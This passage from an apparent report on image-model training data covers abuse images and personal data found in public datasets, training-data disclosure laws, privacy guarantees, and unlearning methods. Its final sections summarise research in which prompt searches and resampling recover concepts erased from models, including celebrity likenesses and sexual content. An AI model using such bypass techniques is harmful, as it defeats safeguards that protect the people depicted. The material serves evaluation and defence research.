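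The corrected figures also change how Amazon compares with other companies. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports from other sources about CSAM in AI training data in 2025, nearly three times Amazon's confirmed total. Some of those reports may also be wrong.

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible abuse images in training data. Meta and Anthropic said that they also scan for them, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. These statements aren't enough to rank the companies by how clean their data is, because a company that reports nothing may have better sources, or may have scanned fewer files or used a stricter threshold. Amazon's count of 4,376 includes only what its scan for known material caught.

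### Faces and documents in CommonPool

Personal data is easier to audit than illegal material because researchers can usually look at the pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. Like LAION-5B, it consists of web addresses and captions from Common Crawl, and the two datasets overlap substantially.

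In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million entries) and used this sample to estimate totals for the whole dataset.

CommonPool's developers tried to protect people by running face-detection software on every image. The download tool blurs the detected faces by default, but users can turn this off. To find faces the software had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where the first had found none. They checked these images by eye and confirmed real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false detections.

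If 854 of 100,000 images contain a missed face, the best estimate for the whole dataset is 0.854% of 12.8 billion, or 109 million. A random sample won't match the whole exactly, and the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the likely error:

$$12.8\times10^{9}\times\left(0.00854 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.00854\times0.99146}{100{,}000}}\right) \approx 109 \pm 7 \text{ million}$$

An earlier version of the paper gave 102 million, the lower end of a narrower interval. The revised version widens the interval to 100–119 million because the researchers made several estimates, each adding a chance of error.

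The interval accounts only for sampling error. The true number of images with unblurred faces is probably higher, because the count leaves out faces that both detectors missed and images in which the first detector found only some of the faces.

Most of the missed faces cover less than 400 pixels (a 20-by-20 square), which is too small to be much use for identification, but many are clear. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a young child. Scaling up these counts in the same way gives roughly 7 million images with names and 6 million with young children, though these estimates are much less precise because the counts are so small.

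The software did not blur every face, which may help explain why models trained on DataComp data could still link names to faces in Webster and Furon's tests.

To find résumés, the researchers used software to read the text in each image, then searched it for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures that weren't résumés left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and matched 168 of the résumés, accepting a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

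The sample was one thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the full dataset from people whom the researchers could find online. The published interval is 136,000–200,000. The earlier version's "at least 142,000" is again the lower end before the adjustment. Without the online check, the estimate would be about 805,000. The search used English terms, so it would have missed many résumés in other languages.

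The sample also contained images of credit cards, passports and driving licences, and a photograph of a child unconscious in hospital whose caption gave the child's full name and condition. About 102,000 images in the sample had GPS data in hidden tags, and 28.6% of those the researchers examined more closely gave a precise position. That suggests around 29 million images in the full dataset give a precise position. An image generator that trains only on pixels and captions wouldn't learn these tags, but anyone who downloads the files can read them.

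By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, although CommonPool's developers had downloaded every image in 2023. In 19% of these failures, the website refused permission. Developers who downloaded the dataset earlier may therefore have photographs that website owners have since blocked access to and that an auditor starting today can't inspect.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

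In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B contained links to 170 identifiable photographs of Brazilian children. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported links to another 190, of Australian children. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name. One caption gave the full names and ages of two young boys and the name of their preschool, information the researchers could not find anywhere else online.

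Many of the pictures came from family blogs, schools or photo-sharing sites, where few people had seen them. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of YouTube's search results. A picture can therefore enter a public dataset even if the person who posted it tried to limit its audience.

Human Rights Watch says it reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and that its totals are likely to be significant undercounts. That must be true, but the counts can't be scaled up to the whole dataset as the CommonPool counts can. If 170 photographs in 5,850 entries were typical, the dataset would contain 170 million pictures of Brazilian children, several times the number of children in Brazil. Human Rights Watch doesn't describe its selection as random, and an investigator looking for children's photographs would naturally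 start where they are common.

LAION confirmed that the Brazilian and Australian photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. In a later submission to a UN committee, Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that it had received no confirmation of the removal by 16 August. LAION announced the removal two weeks later, when it released Re-LAION-5B. It said that Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links, that only some contained private information about children, and that it had removed all the matching links as a precaution.

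LAION also argued that the most effective protection was for children and their guardians to take the pictures off the internet. This would help against future scraping, but families can't remove photographs they don't know are online or that a school or photographer posted.

Human Rights Watch warned that models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce identical copies of their training material, while LAION disputed that they could reproduce personal data verbatim. LAION's denial is hard to defend as a general statement, since Carlini and colleagues had already extracted portraits such as Lotz's. But a model is much less likely to reproduce a family photograph that appears only once in its training data, and Human Rights Watch published no evidence that a model had reproduced any of the 360 pictures.

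### From the dataset to the model

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that LAION-5B contained links to child abuse images. The audit alone could not establish the title's claim that models trained on them. A model would have trained on one of these images only if its developer chose that part of the dataset, downloaded the file while the link worked, and kept it after filtering.

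Some of the matched links would not have met the first of these conditions. Stable Diffusion's first version trained mainly on the English-language part of LAION-5B, and LAION's match counts imply that this part contained between 788 and 1,257 of the 2,236 links. Stability AI told The Register that its models used a filtered subset of the dataset, but did not say whether that subset contained abuse images. It added that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5, the version Stanford discussed.

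Thiel told Hendrix that the early models had trained on a broad cross-section of the data, including images that LAION's software had marked as sexual. If so, the training set very probably included at least some of the abuse images, though only the developers' records could show which ones.

Outsiders can't audit the training data of closed models. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) covers the suit alleging that xAI trained on such material, but xAI's dataset isn't available for an audit like Stanford's. Thiel suspected that other companies' models had the same problem to varying degrees, and noted that researchers had found it in LAION-5B only because the dataset was open.

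Proof that a picture was used in training does not show what the model retained. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the amount of CSAM in the dataset "does not necessarily indicate" a drastic influence on a model's output, because a model may produce such images by combining other things it has learned. The report described some influence as likely and identified repeated copies of the same image as a particular concern, because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim. This fits the evidence that duplication promotes copying, but the audit did not measure this effect in any model.

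Hong and colleagues likewise write that personal information in a training set doesn't guarantee that a model will leak it.

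## What developers can guarantee about training data

Most developers of current image models keep their training data private, so outsiders depend on provenance claims, which are statements about where the data came from, what the developer removed and how it checked. A claim is of little use if outsiders could never discover that it was false. These claims range in strength from statements that rule out almost nothing to a mathematical limit on how much any one photograph can affect the model.

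Claims about where training data came from are separate from the labels, watermarks and signed metadata that mark a finished picture as AI-made. Labels help viewers who might otherwise mistake the picture for a photograph. They don't show whose photographs the model learned from, so a near copy of a stranger's portrait could still be accurately labeled as AI-made.

### "Publicly available data"

A developer that describes its training images as publicly available promises only that anyone could access them when it collected them. That was true of everything in LAION-5B, including the abuse images and the children's photographs from family blogs. Outsiders can't check anything more unless they know which datasets and websites the developer used. Two laws now require developers to publish some of this information.

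The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

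Providers must summarize their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They give the amount of data in one of three broad bands, of which the highest is "more than 1 billion images". They also name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

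Developers must also name each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. A developer that combined 40 public image datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up 2.5%. For licensed pictures, the developer only has to state that it has licences. It does not have to name other private datasets unless their use is already publicly known.

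Even a complete answer would rarely show whether a developer used a particular photograph. A family blog or school website is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a given domain. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used specific content.

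Many developers give less information than the form asks for. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Midjourney answered the question about domains with ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites" and withheld the names of its crawlers, citing confidentiality.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) names the company's crawler, Bingbot, and states that Microsoft paid special attention to images of people, including portraits. But Bingbot also collects pages for Bing's search engine, so a Bingbot visit in a website's logs doesn't show that Microsoft trained on the site. Microsoft describes its top domains as a mix of image hosts, social platforms, shops and regional portals, without naming any. The Commission's notice may have encouraged this by referring to domain names "in a summarised narrative form", although the form itself clearly calls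 for a list.

Black Forest Labs reports that it used no crawler for FLUX 3, but its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) also reports buying data from third parties under confidential agreements. Those suppliers may have scraped the web themselves, and a reader cannot tell whether they did.

FLUX 3 also trained on pictures made by the company's earlier models, so a face that FLUX.2 learned could reach FLUX 3 through a generated picture. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists four versions of FLUX.2 among the models whose required summaries it could not find.

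By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The Lab grades each summary on transparency and on usefulness to the people affected. Midjourney's summary received a D and a D+, Microsoft's a C+ and a C, and FLUX 3's a B and a C. In August, the Lab had assessed 38 summaries and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

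The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a good grade doesn't mean the data is clean. AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) page gives the crawling section 100% for transparency because answering "no" counts as a complete answer.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires less. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

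Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), its statement for California, consists of three short paragraphs and names no dataset. Midjourney writes in its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) that it trains on billions of items, some of which "may incidentally contain personal information". This is more than it used to publish. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on explaining how it acquired its data.

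xAI is trying to overturn the Californian law. A federal judge refused to block enforcement on 4 March 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

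### Checked against a hash list on a given date

A developer can make its promise more specific by naming the test it ran. For example, it can say that on a certain date it compared every file with a particular list of known abuse images and deleted the matches. Anyone with lawful access to the list can repeat the comparison if the dataset is public, and the developer of a private dataset can let the organisation that keeps the list run the check.

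The date matters because child-protection organisations keep adding to their lists. LAION, for example, used lists from July 2024, so it could not find anything those organisations identified later. The developer should also state which type of hash it used and, for a perceptual hash, the threshold.

The image developers' summaries contain none of these details. Midjourney writes that it removes "certain data with known risk" of containing CSAM, and Microsoft writes that it follows "applicable laws and best practices". The AI Accountability Lab found no relevant measures in the illegal-content section of xAI's summary for Grok.

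A developer could also use hashes to exclude ordinary photographs at the request of the people in them. This would work best for someone who knows which pictures of them are online and still has the files.

### Filtered by a classifier with a known miss rate

A classifier can find pictures that nobody has listed, but it makes mistakes. An informative claim therefore includes the share of unwanted pictures it misses, measured on hand-labelled pictures.

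*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a filter that child-safety organisations recommend, which removes all pictures of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Removing only the abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine what it learned from separate pictures.

The researchers tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. Suppose a developer ran a detector this sensitive on the 2.32 billion English-language entries in LAION-5B, and 7% of them showed children. The number of missed pictures would be

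$$2.32\times10^{9} \times 0.07 \times 0.061 \approx 9.9 \text{ million}$$

Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. The larger dataset contained 34.3 million LAION pictures in which software had detected a face. The detector that was most sensitive on this dataset would have taken almost 33 years to process it, so they used a faster one that found 87.3% of the pictures of children.

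An estimated 518,776 such pictures remained, but the detection rate used in that estimate comes from only 237 labelled pictures. Sampling error in that rate alone gives a range of roughly 350,000 to 690,000. A developer who publishes a miss rate should therefore also publish the sample size.

For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested the models with a harmless substitute, images of a child wearing glasses. Like the prohibited material, these images require the models to combine two concepts. Human raters judged the generated images.

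Filtering had some effect. Raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and the children they did see looked at least six years older. But the filtered models still produced the combination fairly often. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

For the model trained on the smaller filtered dataset, 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies that each attempt succeeded about 22% of the time. The model trained on the larger dataset needed nine attempts for the same chance.

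Fine-tuning removed nearly all of this protection. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the filtered version of the larger dataset needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on photographs of specific people, filtering also made no significant difference to the likenesses.

Fine-tuning could also teach a model a concept that a perfect filter had removed from its training data. To simulate such a filter, the researchers used a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get the original model to draw it, but a fine-tuned version drew it wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 pictures. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for models whose weights anyone can download.

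The stand-in may be easier or harder to generate than the prohibited material, and both datasets were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because it would miss more pictures of children. They tested only filtering, but companies that run closed models usually add other safeguards.

Filtering also has side effects. The filtered model trained on the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because many pictures of playgrounds include children. Removing all pictures of people seems to work better, but it greatly limits what the model can draw. According to Creţu and colleagues, Nichol and colleagues trained a model this way and could not get it to draw anyone.

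A developer can support a claim that it has filtered out unwanted pictures by inspecting a random sample of those that remain. If a share $p$ of the remaining pictures is unwanted, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. If the developer checks 100,000 random pictures from a filtered dataset of a billion and finds none that show a child, it can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 30,000 such pictures remain, but it can't rule out that some do.

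### Licensed or consented pictures

Some developers avoid general web scraping and pay for pictures. Adobe promises to train its Firefly models only on licensed content, such as its stock photographs, and public-domain content whose copyright has expired.

Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Firefly Image Model 5 describes a wider range of sources. They include OpenImages, a public dataset of permissively licensed pictures, and private datasets from unnamed third parties. Adobe also searched sites such as Flickr for pictures whose owners had given up their copyright. It used synthetic images too, some generated by Firefly Image Model 5 itself.

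All of this may be lawful and properly licensed, but a copyright licence comes from whoever owns the rights to the picture. A photographer who releases a street scene for anyone to use has not obtained the consent of the people in it. Adobe also says its policy is to scan all its training pictures for CSAM with classifiers, but it doesn't report their miss rate.

Getty Images (2026) makes a stronger claim about its generator, which builds on a model by the company Bria. It reports that the training data consists of 479 million licensed images and includes no public datasets, scraped content, user data or synthetic data. Each supplier must exclude public figures and guarantee that it holds a signed permission, known as a model release, for every identifiable person.

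An auditor could check this claim by choosing training pictures at random and asking for the releases. Bria's system links each picture to its origin, so such an audit should be feasible. Getty mentions periodic audits of the suppliers but publishes no results from them.

The guarantee fails if a supplier is careless or dishonest. A release can also be valid without covering AI training, for example if someone signed it years ago for use in advertising. Consent doesn't prevent a model from copying someone's photo. The people Stable Diffusion reproduced in response to T-shirt prompts were professional models in shop photographs, and many had probably signed releases.

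Getty describes the training data as "fully anonymized" because Bria removes names and other identifying metadata. This should make it harder to generate an image of a particular person by typing their name, but a portrait without a name still shows a recognisable face. A claim about licensed pictures may also not cover the text encoder, which can bring in links between names and faces from its own training data.

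### A record that ties a model to its data

A developer could show auditors a clean, licensed collection and train on something else. To rule this out, the developer has to show that the model's weights came from that collection. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

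An earlier scheme by Jia and colleagues, called proof of learning, illustrates the basic idea. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an organisation that supplies training data could use it. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_T$ and records which pictures it used between one saved version and the next. The verifier starts from a saved version $W_i$, repeats the training on the recorded pictures, and obtains its own version $W'_{i+1}$. The record passes if

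$$\lVert W'_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Repeating every stage of training takes as much computation as the original training, so a verifier would normally check only a sample. If the developer hid a batch of forbidden photographs in one of 1,000 stages, a verifier who repeated 50 randomly chosen stages would have a 5% chance of finding it.

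The developer could also train on a private collection first and present the result as the untrained starting point. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which software derives supposedly random choices such as the starting weights. The verifier can then check that those weights came from the seed.

The tolerance also leaves room for forged records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a developer can use different data to construct a second valid record for the same final weights, the model appears both to have been trained on certain pictures and not to have been trained on them.

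Choi and colleagues detect false records by checking for a temporary effect of training, in which a model overfits to data it has just seen. A verifier with the saved versions of the model can look for this effect soon after a picture was supposedly used, when it is easier to detect than in the finished model. In their experiments, the procedures detected all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time.

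A person in a photograph usually wants proof of the opposite, that the developer did *not* use it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem. It adds that the protocol by Choi and colleagues works only if the developer knows all the data before training starts. That would be an obstacle for Midjourney, which describes its model as continuously trained.

*Training Witnesses* (2026), the newest attempt, is meant to prove both that a model trained on certain data and that it didn't train on other data. Large saved versions of the model made earlier schemes slow, so this one uses quick fingerprints of the model's state at every training step.

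Cryptography offers stronger proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system named ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about the committed data and weights, which could include whether any file matches a list of hashes. But *Training Witnesses* describes such formal proofs as generally expensive and reports that some of these methods work only for tiny networks.

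Even a flawless record could prove only whether a particular file was in the dataset. If that file was absent, the dataset could still contain a resized copy of the same photograph, or 20 other pictures of the same person. To establish that a person was absent, the auditor would also have to search the recorded dataset for their face, and face recognition makes errors. The summaries from Midjourney, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs, Adobe and Getty include no such record.

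### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, whatever the dataset contains. The usual method limits each photograph's influence on the model during training. At each step, the software calculates how each photograph would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

The formal guarantee compares two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For any set $S$ of possible trained models, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

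$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for failure. *RAPID* (2025) follows the common rule of setting $\delta$ below one divided by the number of training images, for example at one in a million for a dataset of celebrity portraits.

The guarantee translates directly into a limit on membership tests. Let $S$ be all the models for which a test would flag a certain photograph. If the photograph was in the training set, the probability of this is the true positive rate (TPR), and otherwise it is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore

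$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The limit applies to every possible test, including any that someone invents later. If $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, the highest possible true positive rates are:

| $\varepsilon$ | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
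| 10 | No limit | No limit |

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of training-set members, compared with 1% for random guessing. At $\varepsilon=10$, the same calculation gives a limit of about 22,000%. Because this is above 100%, it doesn't restrict how many members the test could find. These are worst-case limits, and actual tests may find far fewer members.

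Outsiders can't confirm such a guarantee by examining the finished model, because the guarantee concerns the training procedure. They would need the code, the noise settings and evidence that the developer used them. But a membership test can show that a claim is false. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 71% of training images at a 1% false positive rate. That result would have disproved any claim of an $\varepsilon$ below about 4.3 for those models, because $\ln(0.71/0.01) \approx 4.3$.

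The most important detail is what counts as one record. Developers usually protect each photograph separately, but a person may appear in many. Each photograph changed multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ten photographs protected at $\varepsilon=1$ give the person in them a guarantee of only $\varepsilon=10$, with a larger $\delta$. At a 1% false positive rate, this bound sets no limit on an attack's true positive rate for that person.

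Undetected duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way. A photograph with 100 copies in the training set counts as 100 records. Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near duplicates.

A developer can instead treat all pictures of one person as a single record. But the developer then has to work out which pictures show the same person, probably by running face recognition on the entire dataset, and training usually needs more noise.

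In many private generators, the guarantee also doesn't cover everyone in the training data. Developers often train first on public images without any protection, then apply differential privacy only to a second, private dataset. *RAPID* does this with faces, using the FFHQ portraits as public data and protecting only the celebrity portraits, so the real people in FFHQ aren't covered.

Private training still makes pictures considerably worse. *From Easy to Hard++*, a paper from January 2026, compares the same method with and without privacy on four datasets. At $\varepsilon=10$, *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) reports FID scores two to three times as high, where lower is better:

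| Dataset | Without privacy | $\varepsilon=10$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Second | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| Third | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Fourth | 6.6 | 20.3 |

These are good results for private training, but at $\varepsilon=10$ the formula sets a limit, even for a single photograph, only when the false positive rate is below about one in 22,000. At $\varepsilon=1$, two methods that also used public images had scores between 8.9 and 25.2 on four datasets.

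The models are also tiny. In *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark for private image generators, the diffusion models have about 3.8 million parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion. The benchmark tests faces at up to 128 by 128 pixels, one sixteenth the pixel count of a standard Stable Diffusion image. Results at this scale don't show how private training would affect a commercial generator.

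Larger datasets may help, because the noise matters less when each step averages over more pictures. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that, with 3 million bedroom pictures and the strict setting $\varepsilon=0.5$, ordinary private training produced pictures with "severe color distortion". A weaker guarantee produced sharp pictures, with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy.

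That weaker guarantee treats a blurred version of every picture as public and protects only the remaining detail. This may be acceptable for pictures of bedrooms, but for portraits it depends on how strong the blur is, since Webster and Furon could still link names to faces in models trained on data with blurred faces.

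## Unlearning methods and what tests of them have found

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. A developer who receives a removal request after training can either retrain the model without the disputed pictures or alter the existing model. People call both unlearning, and use the word for three different claims about the result.

### Three meanings of unlearning

The most demanding claim is exact unlearning, which means that the model matches one trained without the data. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same pictures give different weights, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training set, $x$ a photograph and $U$ the unlearning procedure. For every set $S$ of possible models,

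$$P[U(A(D), x) \in S] = P[A(D \setminus \{x\}) \in S]$$

Retraining from scratch automatically meets this definition, but it is very expensive for a large model. A looser definition allows the two probabilities to differ slightly. A model trained with differential privacy meets the looser definition without any unlearning, because no single photograph could have changed the probabilities by much.

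A narrower claim is that the model no longer reproduces a particular training image. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model so that a generation that used to end at the memorised photograph moves toward the photograph's nearest neighbours in the training set instead. The ideal denoiser would do roughly the same if the photograph were removed from the training set, because the most similar remaining pictures would take over its weight.

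Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEND*, aim for the average of several neighbouring pictures, because a single neighbour may itself be a near copy. They made one Stable Diffusion model stop reproducing 48 memorised images at once. The outputs had an SSCD similarity of 0.084 to the originals, compared with 0.094–0.120 for versions of ReTrack. All these scores are far below the usual 0.5 cut-off, so the larger gain was in picture quality, which scored 0.81 against 0.64–0.69. Even with a low similarity score, some other input could still bring the pictures back, as embeddings found by search did after Kowalczuk and colleagues disabled neurons. Pictures may also return later, and *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) notes that recent methods focus on forgetting immediately after a deletion.

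In concept erasure, the developer instead changes the model so that it no longer draws a named person, object or style, regardless of which training images it learned them from.

None of these claims guarantees the others. If a developer retrains a model without one portrait of Barack Obama, the unlearning is exact, but the model can still generate his likeness because it was trained on thousands of other pictures of him. And if a developer erases Ann Graham Lotz's name, a prompt that doesn't mention her could still produce her portrait.

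### How concept erasure works

Most research on unlearning in image generators concerns concept erasure. A well-known early method is ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It fine-tunes the model to move away from the concept. In the form given by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, the edited network $f'$ learns to make this guess when it receives the erased concept $c$:

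$$f'(x_t,t,c) \approx f(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[f(x_t,t,c) - f(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the original network, and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the original network predicts 0.2 for some value without a prompt and 0.3 with the person's name, and $\eta$ is 1, the edited network is trained to predict 0.1. This builds classifier-free guidance with a negative strength permanently into the weights. A related method, Ablating Concepts, trains the model to replace the concept with a more general one, for example to draw an ordinary cat when asked for Grumpy Cat.

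UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training. It edits the cross-attention layers, where a matrix $W$ converts the embedding of each word into information for the picture. The developer chooses a replacement output $v$ for the erased name $e$, such as the output for "person", and a list of words $r$ that should keep their old outputs. A formula then gives the matrix that minimises

$$\lVert We - v\rVert^2 + \sum_r \lVert Wr - W_0 r\rVert^2$$

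where $W_0$ is the original matrix. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts, makes similar edits and adds a small LoRA module for each concept, then merges the modules into the model.

Other methods try to find the parts of the network that matter most for the concept. SalUn calculates which weights most influence the concept and updates only those. ConceptPrune switches off what *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) calls "expert neurons". As with memorised pictures, though, a neuron that triggers a concept does not necessarily store it.

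A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's internal activity into a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAeUron suppresses the features linked to a concept while the model generates a picture, so the autoencoder must run every time. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that this increased generation time by 73% on a fast version of SDXL. Their method uses the autoencoder to work out what one attention block should produce without the concept, then trains the block to produce it, so the finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

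Two other methods are designed to withstand attempts to bypass the erasure. AdvUnlearn searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them. STEREO searches for embeddings that still produce the concept after a first round of erasure, then uses them to find the direction that a second round should remove.

### Ordinary prompts

The easiest test is to prompt the model with the name of the erased concept. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten kinds of object, each erased separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ESD and three other methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in at most 1.2% of pictures on average, and still recognised the other objects in 71–79%.

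Erasing all ten objects from one model is much harder. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with SDXL in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*. After ESD, the classifier still recognised the erased objects in 78% of pictures, compared with 87% before. UCE reduced the figure to zero, but only because it ruined the model. Better settings might have helped, since the researchers were testing these methods as competitors to their own, and several of the methods were designed for smaller models.

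Face recognition alone can overrate a method for erasing people, because a recogniser finds no match when a picture contains no face. *TEA* (2026) therefore also counts how many pictures contain a face. Its benchmark erases one, five or ten celebrities, then tests the model with 250 prompts for them and 2,500 for 100 other celebrities. After UCE, more than 98% of the pictures of erased celebrities still showed a face, so UCE's low recognition scores reflect a change of identity rather than missing faces.

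These tests need software that recognises the person, so nearly all of them use celebrities. A model may have learned a private individual's likeness from a few photographs, and an erasure method could work better or worse on it than on a celebrity's.

### Other starting noise

Many tests of unlearning generate only one image per prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues checked whether that is enough by running each of 200 prompts for sexual content once, then 20 more times with different starting noise. When a prompt's first image did not show the erased content, that content still appeared in 1% to 55% of the later images, depending on the unlearning method.

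Komaei Koma and colleagues call the first result a "safety illusion", but the new noise didn't raise the average failure rate. ESD failed in 14% of single attempts and in about 13% of the larger set. However, one success doesn't show that a prompt is safe. If an erased person appears in 5% of attempts at a prompt, a single attempt will usually miss this, but a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one picture of that person.

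The researchers improved four methods by concentrating the fine-tuning on starting noise that still led to the erased content. This cut the rate at which the content returned by about two-thirds on average, but it made little difference to the erasure of objects, where the failure rate was already around 1%.

### Searched prompts

A user can look for other wording that produces an erased concept, or have software search for it. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models from which ESD or STEREO had erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert. It used 50 cases for each person and counted a success only if a celebrity detector ranked the right person first.

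Against ESD, the three black-box methods succeeded in at most 12% of cases, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights to guide its search, succeeded in 92–100%. Every search against STEREO failed. The results for four erased objects were similar, with UnlearnDiffAtk succeeding in 32–66% of cases against ESD, 2–16% against AdvUnlearn and 2–10% against STEREO.

Methods that account for searched prompts can resist them very well, at least when the developer erases one concept from an older model. Results were much worse in the SDXL experiment with ten objects. The table shows how often the classifier recognised an erased object. AVCE is Deng and colleagues' method, and the last column gives the range over three search methods.

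| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Searched prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 98–99% |
| ESD | 78% | 85–92% |
| MACE | 64% | 79–87% |
| AdvUnlearn | 69% | 70–81% |
| STEREO | 72% | 68–80% |
| AVCE | 8% | 15–17% |

The searches added little for STEREO and AdvUnlearn because ordinary prompts already worked most of the time. Their high rates therefore reflect failed erasure rather than effective searches.

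### Tests that bypass the text

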